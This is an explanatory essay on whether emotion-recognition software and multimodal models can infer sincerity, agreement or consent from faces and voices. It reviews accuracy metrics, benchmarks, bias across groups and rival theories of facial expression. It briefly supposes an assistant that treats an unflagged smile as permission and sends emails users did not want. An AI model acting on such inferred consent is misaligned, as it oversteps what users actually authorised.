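# Can AI systems reliably infer sincerity and consent from faces and voices?

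## What is being inferred, and how is reliability measured?

Affect recognition, also known as emotion recognition, is the automated estimation of a person's emotional state from the face, voice, body or words. Older systems sort faces into a few categories, such as happy or angry. A multimodal model, meaning a large AI model that takes in sound, images or video as well as text, can describe in a sentence how someone in a clip seems to feel. Both rely on a belief much older than the software, that facial movements reveal emotions. In *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered*, a review of research on the face, Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues (2019) found that this belief influences commercial products, psychiatric diagnosis, courtrooms and the training of security officers.

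That belief has a new application in AI assistants, some of which can send messages, buy things or change files for a user. An assistant should not do these things against the user's wishes, and a camera and microphone seem to offer a quick way to check. Judging whether this works requires knowing exactly what the software estimates and how to test whether the estimate is right.

Suppose an AI assistant drafts an email apologising to a client for a late delivery and offers to send it. The user smiles and says "fine", and the software scores her face and voice as happy. Does the assistant have permission to send it?

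### Five different targets

Her smile and her "fine" could be evidence about several questions that are easy to confuse. One is whether she is sincere, meaning that she says what she believes or professes an attitude she has. If she thinks the draft is poor and says "fine" to end the conversation, she is insincere. Philosophers disagree about borderline cases, and *The Trouble with Being Sincere* (2020) discusses counterexamples to the simple rule that an assertion is insincere exactly when the speaker does not believe it, but the rule is good enough for this email example.

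Agreement means accepting a claim or a plan. The user may agree that the delivery was late and that the client deserves an apology, but still not want this email to go out today.

Consent is permission that makes an act allowable, given by someone competent, informed and free to refuse. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent*, one person consents to another's doing a particular thing, under a particular description. A man who lets a physician touch him as part of a cancer examination has permitted that examination, not touching in general. *Understanding, Communication, and Consent* argues that competence and freedom are not enough, because the person must also understand what she is authorising. Dougherty's *Consent* (2021) treats it as an open question whether a mental attitude is enough or consent needs some outward act.

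For AI assistants, endorsement is a user's considered approval of a particular action, rather than a pleasant reaction to it. A user might smile at a well-turned sentence in a draft without having considered the draft itself. Distress is pain, fear or psychological suffering, whether or not the person reports it. A user may smile even while badly worried about losing a client.

In ordinary life, these states can occur without one another. A frightened patient can give valid consent to an operation. An employee who thinks an email is unwise can still permit a colleague to send it. A user can sincerely say "fine" about a message's wording without saying whether to send it. So even a perfect detector of one of these states would give wrong answers about the others.

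### From the recording to permission

Concluding from the laptop's camera that the assistant may press send takes several inferences, and each can introduce an error. They lead from the recorded signal to a facial movement or vocal feature, then to the expression that observers perceive, the felt state, the belief or intention, and finally the moral or legal status of the act.

Software may use the camera's pixels to estimate facial action units, which are coded movements of one facial muscle or muscle group, such as raising the inner brow. It may use the microphone's sound wave to estimate prosody, which is the pitch, loudness, timing and rhythm of speech. Speaking also moves the face, and Hong, Kulić and Tian (2026) note in *I'm Not Mad, Just Focused* that this can confound the analysis of natural expressions. For example, the user's lips may have stretched because she was halfway through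 a word. A poor microphone may also lose the flat pitch that would have made her "fine" sound grudging.

Even if the software correctly detects that her lip corners are up and her cheeks are raised, people looking at her would also use the rest of the scene. A colleague who had just overheard her argument with the client would see a wry smile, while the software would label it happy. Hong and colleagues showed this kind of mismatch using 36 clips of a robot handing people craft materials. Human observers tended to describe the participants in neutral or positive terms, such as focused or content. A conventional face classifier, paired with an object detector, produced more negative descriptions.

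The system must next infer how a person feels from how they look. Hoque, McDuff and Picard (2012), in *Exploring Temporal Patterns in Classifying Frustrated and Delighted Smiles*, asked 27 people to complete a web form rigged to frustrate them. It rejected their entries, required more text and then presented nearly impossible picture puzzles. Participants reported significant frustration, yet in 90% of cases they smiled. In a separate experiment, 15 other people acted out frustration while recalling a frustrating experience, and in 90% of those cases they did not smile. A system trained on acted examples would therefore learn that frustrated people rarely smile, although participants usually smiled when their frustration was real.

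In the same study, a classifier that tracked how each smile developed over time separated frustrated smiles from delighted ones with 92% accuracy, while human judges scored below chance on the frustrated ones. The smiles therefore contained information that people missed. But the classifier only had to choose between two categories, both created by the experimenters, and a smile in an office can also be polite, embarrassed, ironic or relieved.

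Correctly identifying a user's feeling does not establish what she intends. She may be delighted with a draft email because the work is nearly over, but still plan to reread it after lunch. Or she may wince at every line because she hates having to apologise, but want the email sent immediately.

Even if she intends the email to go, whether the assistant may send it also depends on facts that are not about her face. She may not have noticed that the assistant added the client's whole mailing list to the recipients. Company rules may require her manager's approval, or the manager may have just told her to say yes or lose her job.

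The National Research Council's 2003 review *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* describes a similar chain. In one theory of the polygraph, lying produces psychological arousal, the arousal produces bodily changes, the machine records those changes, and a score turns the record into a judgement. The test's validity depends on every step. As a rough illustration, if each of the five steps in the email case held nine times out of ten, independently of the others, all five would hold only 59% of the time. Real errors are not independent, and two can cancel out. Still, a strong result at one step is no evidence about the next, and most published accuracy figures for affect recognition concern the early steps.

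### Right according to whom?

Researchers score a system by comparing its answers with a ground truth, an independent standard. For emotions, the candidates include what observers perceive, what the person reports and what an actor was told to perform. Which one researchers choose can affect the score more than which model they test.

El-Tawil, Sampath and Mower Provost (2026), in *What You Feel Is Not What They See*, trained a speech model on podcast clips labelled by listeners, then applied it to unscripted monologues whose speakers had rated their own state. For activation, the scale from calm to excited, the model's agreement with outside observers was 0.48, on a measure where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. Its agreement with the speakers' own ratings was about 0.03. The observers' labels showed no agreement with the speakers' ratings either.

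The models predicted valence, the scale from negative to positive, more accurately. Most reached roughly 0.3 against self-report, and some reached 0.6 to 0.8 on passages that a language model estimated were personally important to the speaker. On those passages the models that used transcripts consistently beat the one that used sound, so much of the useful information was in the words. The gap between observers' labels and self-report was also small in a set of acted conversations whose speakers had rated themselves after watching the recording.

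Hong and colleagues found a similar drop with video. Descriptions by Gemini, Google's multimodal model, scored 0.860 for similarity of meaning with observers' descriptions, and 0.693 with users' own accounts of what they felt. Some of the drop may have other causes, because the two figures come from different tasks and the users wrote their accounts after the event. Even sparse descriptions can also score high on this scale. The conventional system scored 0.771 against observers' descriptions with output like "neutral person, scissors, chair".

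Neither standard would be adequate for the email. A fair test of permission would need something like the user's answer to a direct question, asked while she could see the final text and the list of recipients. Matching observers' labels 95% of the time would not show that a system can detect permission.

### What the accuracy figures mean

Suppose a developer does collect such answers and builds a detector for hidden objections, cases where the user said "fine" but does not want the email sent. The detector's sensitivity is the share of hidden objections it flags. Its specificity is the share of willing users it leaves unflagged. The base rate is the share of all tested occasions that are hidden objections. The positive predictive value is the share of flagged cases that are hidden objections.

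Most detectors produce a score, and someone has to choose the threshold above which a score counts as a flag. A lower threshold catches more objections but raises more false alarms. The area under the curve (AUC) summarises performance across all thresholds. The curve plots sensitivity against the false alarm rate as the threshold moves. The AUC is the chance that the detector scores a random true case above a random non-case, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

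The same AUC can therefore result from many different patterns of error. The National Research Council works through three thresholds on a single curve with an AUC of 0.8. The table applies those thresholds to 1,000 proposed emails, with an invented base rate of 5%, or 50 hidden objections.

| Threshold | Sensitivity | Specificity | Objections caught | Objections missed | False alarms | Positive predictive value |
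|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High ("friendly") | 50% | 88% | 25 | 25 | 114 | 18% |
| Balanced | 72.5% | 72.5% | 36 | 14 | 261 | 12% |
| Low ("suspicious") | 88% | 50% | 44 | 6 | 475 | 8% |

A vendor could truthfully advertise the same AUC for all three rows. In one row, the system sends 25 unwanted emails. In another, it sends 6 but asks half of the willing users an unnecessary question. Mathematics alone can't determine which row is right, because that depends on how bad an unwanted email is compared with an unnecessary question. The National Research Council treats that comparison as a value judgement for whoever sets the policy.

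The positive predictive values are low because hidden objections are rare in this example. The National Research Council gives a more extreme example for a lie detector with an AUC of 0.8 and a sensitivity of 50%. A positive result is right 81% of the time when half the people tested are lying, but only 0.4% of the time when one in 1,000 is lying.

Base rates can also make a system look better than it is. Of the emails that the balanced detector leaves unflagged, 98% come from willing users. This is weaker evidence for sending them automatically than it seems, because 95% of all users were willing in the first place. Percentage correct is an even worse guide. Software that never flagged anything would be right on 950 of the 1,000 emails, but it would send all 50 that the users did not want sent.

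### Consistent, valid and good enough

In the study of measurement, "reliability" means only that a procedure gives the same result when repeated, or that different raters reach the same conclusion. Validity is whether the procedure measures what it is supposed to measure. Software that labelled every raised lip corner "approval" could be perfectly reliable, because it would return the same answer each time a clip was replayed, but it would be wrong about nearly everyone who smiled at Hoque's broken web form.

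The National Research Council distinguishes two kinds of validity. Criterion validity is how well a test's results match the ground truth. Construct validity requires a theory of why the test works, with evidence that each mechanism in the theory operates. The distinction matters for models that produce a verdict from video without estimating any of the intermediate steps. High criterion validity may make such a model useful in the setting where it was tested. But without some account of why it works, the developers have little basis for expecting it to work on other people, in other settings, or on someone who is trying to fool it.

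Performance tends to be worse in general use than in the original tests. The National Research Council notes that this is true of most medical tests, because early studies use clear-cut cases, expert staff and ideal conditions. Results can also vary widely between studies. In laboratory studies of the polygraph with false alarm rates of about 10%, sensitivity ranged from 43% to 100%.

In the everyday sense of "fit to be relied on", a system can be called reliable only for a particular use. The National Research Council wrote of lie detection that "each application requires separate evaluation on its own terms." Hong and colleagues had a robot botch a delivery and then adapt its apology to the user's apparent mood, and 31 of 40 participants preferred this to a fixed apology. Gemini's descriptions of participants' feelings were not detectably more accurate for those who preferred the adapted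 apology than for those who did not. A rough guess was good enough for wording an apology to most people, although one participant found the repeated apology "very disrespectful".

The balanced detector in the table might likewise be good enough to prompt a question. For every 1,000 proposed emails, the assistant would ask "Shall I send it now?" about 297 times. Most of those questions would be unnecessary, but they would give 36 users a chance to stop an email they did not want sent. If the assistant instead took the absence of a flag as permission to act, it would send 14 emails against users' wishes. A company might accept that for a routine apology, but the same detector, with the same AUC, would be far too weak if the proposed action were a bank transfer or the deletion of a shared folder.

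## How do emotion-recognition systems work, and what do their scores measure?

Software that infers emotions from facial expressions usually works in three steps, which Dupré, Krumhuber and colleagues describe in *A performance comparison of eight commercially available automatic classifiers* (2020). It first finds a face in the video and follows it from frame to frame. It then locates landmarks, such as the corners of the mouth and the ends of the eyebrows, and measures how they move. Finally, a classifier trained on labelled examples assigns the pattern of movement to a category such as happiness or fear.

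Many systems estimate action units after locating facial landmarks and before assigning an emotion category. The psychologists Paul Ekman and Wallace Friesen devised these units in the 1970s, as part of the Facial Action Coding System, so that researchers could record what a face did without first deciding what it meant. The system has 44 action units, and coding them by hand was slow. Campolo's *Labels and Emotions* traces how this problem brought Ekman together with computer scientists. In a 1992 report to the US National Science Foundation, Ekman estimated that one minute of facial expressions took an hour to code, and that a coder needed about 100 hours of training.

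The same report sketched a solution in which a neural network turns the 900 brightness values of a 30-by-30-pixel picture into a label. Each wrong label leads to small corrections in the network until the errors level off. Today's face classifiers are far larger but learn in much the same way.

Inferring emotions from movements is less straightforward. *Human Observers and Automated Assessment of Dynamic Emotional Facial Expressions* reports tests in which raised lip corners were typical of happiness and parted lips of surprise. A lowered brow was typical of both anger and sadness, and the software needed other action units to distinguish them. A user may also lower her brow simply because she is peering at a long list of recipients.

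The final word "happy" also hides a good deal of arithmetic. Krumhuber, Küster and colleagues (2020), in *Human and machine validation of 14 databases of dynamic facial expressions*, spell it out for Facet, a commercial program. For every frame, Facet gives each of six emotions an evidence score *e*, which estimates the probability *p* that an expert human coder would recognise that emotion:

*p* = 1 / (1 + 10^(−*e*))

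A score of 0 means even odds, or 50%, and a score of 1 means odds of 10 to 1, or about 91%. The researchers converted the scores to odds, added them up across all the frames of a clip, and chose the emotion with the largest share of the total. If the odds for happiness totaled 30 and the odds for the other five emotions together totaled 10, they would label the clip happy with a "confidence" of 75%.

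A 75% share for happiness does not mean a 75% chance that the person is happy. The six shares have to add up to 100%, so one emotion gets the largest share even if the face shows none of them. Brief peaks also have a large effect, because one frame with a score of 2 adds as much as 100 frames with a score of 0, which is four seconds of video at 25 frames a second. The underlying scores estimate what a trained observer would see.

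### From a voice to a label

Older voice software takes measurements from the sound wave that its developers chose in advance, such as pitch, loudness, speaking rate and the length of pauses. It summarises each measurement over the clip and passes the resulting numbers to a classifier.

Newer systems learn their own features. The speech model that El-Tawil and colleagues tested began as WavLM, a neural network that had learned general patterns of speech from recordings without emotion labels. WavLM turns a clip into a series of number lists, which the system averages into a single list. Two small output layers then convert that list into ratings of activation and valence. The researchers trained these two layers and the last few layers of WavLM to reproduce listeners' ratings.

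Listeners apparently judge how worked up someone is largely from the voice, and how pleased they are largely from the words. On podcast clips, the speech model's agreement with listeners about activation was 0.65, while models given only the transcript reached about 0.32. For valence in the unscripted monologues, agreement was higher from transcripts, at 0.62 to 0.64, than from sound, at 0.42.

### Asking a multimodal model

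Users can ask a multimodal model about a person's emotions directly, instead of running the whole chain of steps. The model converts video frames, and in some models the soundtrack, into the same kind of internal representation it uses for text, and then generates a reply. Hong and colleagues used Gemini to judge how participants had reacted to the robot's botched delivery. They sent it a short clip with the request "Please describe what emotions the human is expressing in 1-2 sentences," and it took about seven seconds to answer.

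Using the whole scene is an advantage, but it is not the same as reading faces better. Hong and colleagues also made Gemini choose one of seven emotion words, as a conventional classifier does. Its choices scored 0.808 for similarity to observers' descriptions, against 0.799 for the classifier, a difference that could be due to chance. Gemini was more clearly ahead at naming the relevant objects.

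A prompt can also ask for a confidence rating, though the rating may be a poor guide to accuracy. In *Beyond Acoustic Emotion Recognition* (2026), Gemini labelled 535 acted German recordings in its own words and rated its confidence in each label. The average confidence was 0.82, but only 30.1% of the labels matched the dataset's. Some mismatches arose because Gemini could use any word while the dataset had a short fixed list, even though the researchers counted "annoyance" as anger. But Gemini's confidence was almost as high, at 0.81, when it mislabelled bored voices, so a developer could not have removed the errors by discarding low-confidence answers.

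### Three kinds of label

Each clip's label comes from the instruction given to a performer, observers' judgements or the person's own report.

When each clip is labeled with the emotion the speaker was told to perform, accuracy is how often the system identifies that emotion. For example, in *VocalAffectBench*, Debaupte, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026) had speakers record the same short script in three assigned emotions, so the words would not reveal the answer. A reviewer then removed clips in which the performance was wrong or unclear. Removing them makes the test cleaner but excludes the ambiguous deliveries that are common in ordinary speech.

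Software can be more accurate than people at identifying which emotion someone was told to show. In *Real-Time Emotion Recognition Performance of Mobile Devices*, a method using an iPhone's face-tracking data identified the instructed emotion in 68.3% of recordings, while three human raters identified it in 52% to 65%. Because the people in the recordings were following instructions, neither figure measures how accurately the software or the raters could identify what they felt.

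When a system is tested against observers' labels, its accuracy measures how well it agrees with people who watched or listened to the clip. Those people often disagree with one another. For *Chehre* (2026), a dataset of expression videos, 1,242 participants at a North American university picked the label that best described each expression. Their agreement was 0.305 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

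Guo, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *EmoS*, found similar disagreement when three annotators labelled each of 4,403 Chinese video clips with one of seven basic categories, or as "unsure". All three chose the same label for 2,001 clips (45%), and each chose a different label for 366. The researchers then chose a final label for each clip using a statistical method that gives more weight to annotators it estimates to be reliable. They also reviewed the labels that other researchers had given to clips from the sitcom *Friends* years earlier, and changed 24% of those labels. The same answer from a model could therefore be marked wrong under the old labels and right under the new ones.

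When the labels are self-reports, accuracy is how often the system's answer matches the person's. Montag, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *The Emotion Labeling Problem in Affective Computing Research*, suggest having people label their own recordings straight away, because a grieving person may put on a happy face. But they accept that self-report is imperfect too, since some people are poor judges of their own feelings. Self-reports are also hard to collect because only the person recorded can supply them, and large datasets rarely include them.

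In the staged customer-service conversations of *A Customer Journey in the Land of Oz* (2025), participants and outside annotators labelled the emotions in the participants' messages. Agreement between an annotator and a participant averaged only about 0.21 on Krippendorff's alpha. The messages were written, so a bad camera or a noisy microphone cannot explain the gap. The gap can be even wider for activation in speech, as the monologues showed.

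This limits what anyone can conclude from a high score against observers. Suppose a model matches observers on 90% of clips, and the observers' labels match what people felt on 60%. The model is then right about the feeling on between 50% and 70% of clips, depending on whether the observers were right or wrong on the clips where it disagrees with them. Raising its agreement with observers to 100% would leave it right about feelings on exactly 60% of clips, so better engineering cannot remove the limit while observers' labels remain the target.

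### From posed to spontaneous expressions

Developers trained most early face classifiers on posed expressions, and vendors could quote high scores on similar material. Dupré and colleagues cite earlier tests on standardised photographs in which Facet scored 97% and a rival, FaceReader, 89%. They then ran a harder test, comparing eight commercial programs with 14 human judges on 937 short videos.

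In 467 of the videos, people posed one of six emotions following a psychologist's instructions. The other 470 showed students reacting to ten minutes of film and television scenes intended to provoke particular emotions. The judges chose one of six emotions or "no/other emotion" for each video. A program's answer was the emotion to which it gave the highest score.

The human judges matched the databases' labels 72% of the time, and the programs 54% on average. Facet was the best program at 62%, and the weakest scored 48%. The two best programs came close to the judges on posed expressions, but most programs did worse on spontaneous ones. The programs' mistakes also resembled the judges' mistakes on posed clips but much less so on spontaneous clips, which suggests that the software was not using the same cues as people.

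Scores like 48% are well above the 17% expected from guessing among six emotions, but only slightly above the 42% that a program would have scored on the spontaneous clips by always answering "happiness". Those clips were badly unbalanced, with 196 for happiness and only three for anger. The database's creators had also labelled them by their own judgement, so even the spontaneous half of the test measured agreement with observers. The true loss of accuracy in identifying feelings could be larger or smaller than the measured loss.

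Krumhuber and colleagues tested Facet and 124 human judges on 162 clips from 14 databases and found no overall human advantage. Facet scored 65.4% and the judges averaged 65.1%. Both did better on posed clips than on spontaneous ones. This seems to be partly because the posed expressions were stronger. The judges rated the posed clips as more intense (4.5 against 3.7 on a seven-point scale) and were more often right about intense expressions.

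Weak expressions can be much harder for software to recognize than for people. Dupré and colleagues describe a test by Yitzhak and colleagues in which a forerunner of Facet scored 89% on intense, stereotypical expressions but 21% on subtle ones. Human observers' scores fell only from 88% to 79%. Someone reading a draft email alone at a desk will probably show more subtle expressions than intense ones.

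### Current models

Those commercial programs are no longer current, and researchers have since tested general-purpose models on broader material. *E³mo-Bench* (Gao, Jia and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 models with questions about 2,524 videos. Some questions are about the emotion a person in the video expresses, and others are about the emotion the video evokes in viewers. The table shows its results for expressed emotion alongside those of Guo and colleagues and Debaupte and colleagues.

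| Test | Material | Correct answer | Results | Simple baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | Video, mostly from film and television | Observers' labels, many drafted by AI and checked by people | GPT-5.4 70.4%; Claude Sonnet 4.6 67.3% | About 40% by guessing |
| Guo and colleagues | Video from film and television | Observers' labels | Qwen-3 with extra training 70.3%; Gemini-3 about 61% | About 35% by always answering "neutral" |
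| Debaupte and colleagues | 280 acted voice recordings | Instructed emotion, checked by a reviewer | Gemini 3.5 Flash 44.3%; Hume's voice-emotion model 38.0%; OpenAI's gpt-realtime-2 27.9% | 14.3% by guessing |

All the models in the table do better than the baselines, so they extract information about expressions. But the percentages are not comparable with one another, because many of Gao and colleagues' questions have a yes-or-no answer, while a model in the voice test has to pick one of seven emotions. When Gao and colleagues asked models to compare the expressed emotions in two videos, the best score fell to 54.9%, against 40% for guessing.

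The labels also complicate the ranking. GPT-5.4 helped draft the labels for most of Gao and colleagues' videos before people checked them, so its score may partly reflect agreement with its own drafts. Qwen-3 led Guo and colleagues' test after training on that dataset, which raised its combined measure of sensitivity and positive predictive value for disgust from 0.30 to 0.75. Qwen-3 may have become better at recognizing disgust, or it may have learned when these annotators use the word. Only a test against other annotators' labels could distinguish these explanations.

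None of these tests scores a model against what people say they felt. Their "natural" videos are often scenes from drama, where a viewer can correctly see that a character is furious even though the actor isn't angry. The evidence on self-report is weaker and comes from smaller studies, such as Hong and colleagues' study of robot deliveries. Newer models may well score higher than those in the table, but if the labels stay the same, the scores will still measure how well models recognize expressions.

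The voice results show how an average can mislead. Debaupte and colleagues also scored the models on the simpler question of whether a voice was positive, neutral or negative, leaving out surprise. Two-thirds of the remaining clips were negative, so answering "negative" every time would have scored 66.7%. The best model scored slightly less, at 66.2%, although that sounds much better than 44.3%.

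Fear is a useful case because a product might request human help when it detects fear. Across the six systems tested, only 15% of the answers for fearful clips were "fearful", and nearly half were "neutral". When a system did answer "fearful", it was right 78% of the time. That figure depends on one in seven test clips being fearful. In a product where only one call in 100 was fearful, it would fall to about 18% if the error rates stayed the same.

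Emotion-recognition systems can also be less accurate on negative emotions than on positive ones. In *Generative AI emotion recognition from bodily gestures and vocal tone*, the best of three Gemini models identified 85% of positive bodily gestures, compared with 76% for human observers. On negative gestures, the three models scored between 51% and 59%, while people scored 77%. An assistant with that pattern of errors would be better at noticing pleasure than displeasure, so it could miss objections.

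### Differences between groups of people

Accuracy also varies between demographic groups. *Faces of Fairness* (Hosseini, Pourramezan Fard and Mahoor, 2025) examined four widely used collections of face images and seven models. All four collections were demographically skewed, most of all by race. The study also compared each model's accuracy and errors across age, gender and race groups. ViT and CLIP, two models built on the newer transformer design, had the largest overall bias, although they were often at least as accurate as the others. Two older designs, ResNet and XceptionNet, had the smallest. A developer who chose a model for its accuracy alone could therefore end up with one of the most biased.

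More data may not solve this. Hosseini and colleagues cite Xu and colleagues, who found that adding altered copies of training images did little to help a model that was already biased. They also cite Abdullah and colleagues, who found that the attention mechanisms in some models, which determine how much each part of an image counts, give less weight to darker-skinned faces.

The results on age are less uniform. *AI revolution in healthcare and medicine and the (re-)emergence of inequalities* cites a study by Kim and colleagues in which each of four emotion-recognition systems was least accurate on older adults. Wrinkles and changes in skin texture are a plausible cause, since most training images show younger people. But *Automatic Coding of Facial Expressions of Pain* compared FaceReader's action units with those of human coders and found only a small age gap. When FaceReader reported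 a movement, human coders confirmed it more often on younger faces, but the other measures of agreement did not differ by age.

Culture is harder to assess because it affects the labels as well as the faces. Hosseini and colleagues cite an analysis of seven datasets by Li and colleagues, who identified cultural differences as one of the main sources of bias. Many tests avoid the problem by using a narrow sample. Every speaker in Debaupte and colleagues' recordings has a General American accent, so their results give no error rate for anyone else. The observers can also be a narrow group. The people who labelled the *Chehre* videos had an average age of 20. If young American students misread the expressions of older people or foreigners, a model that made the same mistake would be scored as correct.

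Comparisons by age, gender and race also leave out disability. Facial palsy weakens or stops movement in part of the face, and Parkinson's disease often reduces movement across the whole face. Autistic people's expressions may differ from those in the training clips. A system that classifies typical movements will probably make more errors on people in these groups, but its average score on other people can't show how many more. To measure that, a developer would need recordings of people with each condition, preferably with their own accounts of what they felt. Without them, software might label a user with Parkinson's "neutral" whether she was delighted or appalled.

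## Does a face show what a person feels?

Most emotion software learns from observers' labels, so how well it detects feelings depends on whether faces reveal them. Psychologists have debated whether they do for about a century. According to basic emotion theory, a few emotions each have a characteristic, largely universal expression. According to constructionist theory, the brain assembles each instance of emotion from context and learned concepts, so expressions of the same emotion vary.

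The two theories have different implications for developers. If basic emotion theory is right, a user who smiles while saying "fine" to a draft email is signaling happiness, perhaps faintly or in a disguised way, and better cameras and models should read that signal more accurately. If constructionists are right, a smile has no fixed emotional meaning, so a better camera will only measure the smile more precisely.

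### The case for universal expressions

Basic emotion theorists usually start with anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise. They think these emotions evolved along with their expressions, which helped both the person making them and the people who saw them. Widening the eyes in fear enlarges the field of view and alerts others to a threat. Wrinkling the nose in disgust lets in less contaminated air and warns others off bad food.

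If expressions evolved in this way, people everywhere should recognise them. In the 1960s Paul Ekman and his colleagues showed photographs of posed faces to people in countries including the United States, Brazil and Japan, and asked them to pick a matching emotion word from a short list. Most picked the same words. But they could have learned the same expressions from films and magazines, so Ekman went to Papua New Guinea to study the Fore, who had little contact with outsiders.

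Many of the Fore could not read, so Ekman and Wallace Friesen replaced the word list with very short stories. They told each adult, for example, that a man's child had died and he felt very sad, then asked which of three photographs showed his face. Most people pointed to the expected photograph for most emotions, although they often confused fear with surprise.

Ekman also tested whether Americans could recognize emotions posed by Fore villagers, in a study that Barrett and colleagues describe in their 2019 review. The villagers heard a story and showed how their faces would look in that situation. Ekman then played videotapes of nine of them to 34 American students, who chose among six emotions. The students correctly identified happiness in 73% of cases, sadness in 68%, anger in 51% and disgust in 46%. They did no better than chance on surprise (27%) and fear (18%).

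About half the American students recognised an angry Fore face, although they would not have understood the Fore word for "angry". This is good evidence that the link between faces and emotion words is not an arbitrary convention, as the words themselves are.

Modern basic emotion theorists think each emotion has a prototypical expression around which real expressions vary. For anger, the prototype might be lowered brows, wide eyes and tightened lips. They attribute larger departures to other processes, including display rules, which are social norms about which feelings to show. Two of the theory's defenders, Dacher Keltner and Daniel Cordaro, wrote in 2017 that no set of facial movements corresponds one-to-one with every experience of an emotion.

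### The constructionist account

Constructionists think that a word like "anger" refers to a varied set of events. Lisa Feldman Barrett, the psychologist who led the 2019 review, is the best-known advocate of this view. It starts from the idea that the brain predicts what the body will need and prepares it to act. *A New Framework for How the Brain Compresses Our Noisy World* (Downes, 2026) quotes a *Quanta Magazine* article that compares emotion categories in Barrett's theory to predictive "action plans", which trigger behaviour that has worked before.

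The facial expressions that have worked for a person before vary with the situation. Someone angry at a stuck lid may scowl and push harder, while someone angry at a powerful customer may smile and choose her words carefully. In a constructionist account, both faces are equally genuine expressions of anger because each suits the person's goal.

A basic emotion theorist would say instead that anger gave the person smiling at the customer an impulse to scowl, which they suppressed. Both explanations fit what a camera records, so more examples of angry people smiling can't settle the dispute. Settling it would require independent evidence of the suppressed scowl.

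Electrodes on the skin can detect muscle contractions too small to see, so they might provide some evidence. But Barrett and colleagues found only 123 published articles that used this method, and most measured one to six muscles. None recorded people's natural facial movements in everyday life.

Constructionists also argue that people in Ekman's matching studies could often get the answer by elimination, because they had only three photographs or six words to choose from. Someone might pick the right photograph just by noticing that one face looks unpleasant and the other two do not. Barrett and colleagues rated agreement in urban societies as moderate to strong when people chose from a list, but only weak to moderate when they could use their own words.

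Later studies of small-scale societies were also less favourable to the theory. Ekman had photographed the Fore in daily life and labelled each picture with an emotion based on what he knew of the situation. When researchers showed the same photographs to Trobriand Islanders, who also live in Papua New Guinea, the islanders gave the expected labels no more often than chance, whether they used their own words or chose from a list of nine. They also reliably interpreted the wide-eyed, gasping face that is supposed to show fear as a threat. *Emotion Perception in Hadza Hunter-Gatherers* reported two studies in northern Tanzania that found "little evidence of universal emotion perception".

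These results weaken the claim that everyone recognises the same six expressions, but they don't explain why the American students succeeded with Fore faces. Some expressions may be widely recognisable without being universal. All these studies measure what people think a face means, not what the person making it feels.

### Four tests for a telltale face

Barrett and colleagues call inferring anger from a scowl a reverse inference. Studies usually measure sensitivity, the probability that an angry person scowls, *p*(scowl | anger). But emotion software needs the positive predictive value, the probability that a scowling person is angry, *p*(anger | scowl).

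The review sets four tests that a facial movement must pass to count as a sign of a particular emotion. It calls sensitivity "reliability". The table applies the tests to scowling and gives the review's findings on spontaneous expressions in adults.

| Test | Question about scowling | Evidence on the six emotions |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | Do people usually scowl when they are angry? | Weak |
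| Specificity | Do people rarely scowl when they are not angry? | Largely unknown, because most studies do not report it |
| Generalisability | Do the answers hold in other settings and cultures? | Similar in laboratories and everyday settings; no studies in remote societies |
| Validity | Is there independent proof that the person is angry? | Almost never tested |

Barrett and colleagues counted rates of 70% to 90% as strong evidence, 40% to 69% as moderate and 20% to 39% as weak. They adapted these thresholds from earlier work by Keltner and Jonathan Haidt rather than inventing a tougher standard for their opponents. But that work was about how often people recognise expressions, and Barrett and colleagues assumed that the same thresholds suit how often people produce them. A movement that occurs in only 30% of angry episodes could still be a useful sign of anger if it almost never occurred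 otherwise.

Validity is the hardest test to meet because checking whether a scowl reveals anger requires some other way of knowing that the person is angry, and no bodily measurement provides one. Sweating, for example, can increase, decrease or stay the same during anger. Researchers therefore usually rely on what people say they feel, or assume that an insult made the person angry.

It can be wrong to assume that a facial expression shows a specific emotion. In one experiment, researchers gave seven-month-old babies a biscuit, then took it away and put it out of reach. The babies appeared to scowl, and the researchers concluded that they were expressing anger. Years later, members of the same team decided that these facial movements indicated distress more generally and were not reliable signs of anger.

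### How often people scowl when angry

A 2017 meta-analysis by Juan Durán and colleagues pooled results from 37 articles on studies that recorded people's faces while something provoked an emotion. People made the predicted facial movements more often than chance would explain for every emotion except fear, but most of the time they did not make them.

An expanded version covered 76 studies and 4,487 people. On average, people made the predicted expression in 22% of emotional episodes, ranging from 11% to 35% depending on the emotion. Barrett's summaries of this research put the rate of scowling during anger between just under 30% and about 35%. In studies that measured intensity, the average correlation between the strength of an expression and the strength of the emotion was 0.31, so differences in emotion account for only about 10% of the differences in expression.

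An unreasonably strict standard does not explain these averages, because the 2017 analysis also counted studies that looked for only one part of an expression, such as a lowered brow. When Durán and colleagues considered only complete expressions, the rates were even lower.

Strong emotions do not always produce the expected face, even outside the laboratory. This matters because defenders of basic emotion theory could reasonably object that laboratories rarely provoke strong emotions. A short film clip may make someone only slightly angry, and slight anger may not show. Two studies looked instead at judo fighters who had just won their matches. In these studies, 8 of 55 winners and 25 of 119 winners gave the full smile with raised cheeks that is supposed to show happiness. In the first study, all eight smiled while interacting with someone. Whether a fighter was engaging with an audience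 predicted these smiles better than the fighter's reported happiness did.

Treating scowls as signs of anger can produce false alarms as well as missed anger, because people can also scowl when they are concentrating, confused or squinting at small print. Suppose someone is angry in 100 of 1,000 observed moments and scowls in 35 of those 100. The chance that a given scowl signals anger then depends on how often she scowls in the other 900. The rates in the first column are invented because research has not established the real ones.

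| Share of non-angry moments with a scowl | Scowls with anger | Scowls without anger | Chance that a scowl means anger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 35 | 18 | 66% |
| 10% | 35 | 90 | 28% |
| 35% | 35 | 315 | 10% |

In the last row, she scowls just as often when she is not angry as when she is, so seeing her scowl leaves the chance that she is angry at 10%, the same as before anyone looked at her face. People in all three rows scowl equally often when angry, so a study that recorded only angry people could not show whether a scowl is useful evidence of anger.

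The absence of a scowl is also weak evidence that a person isn't angry. In the middle row, people are angry in 65 of the 875 moments without a scowl, or about 7%, compared with 10% of all moments.

### What people pose and what they do

Barrett and colleagues suggest that people's idea of what an angry face looks like is partly a shared stereotype. In one study, students in China, India, Japan, Korea and the United States heard short descriptions such as "You have been insulted, and you are very angry about it", then posed the matching expression. Their angry, fearful and surprised poses agreed moderately to strongly with the predicted expressions. People's spontaneous expressions during emotional episodes agreed much less.

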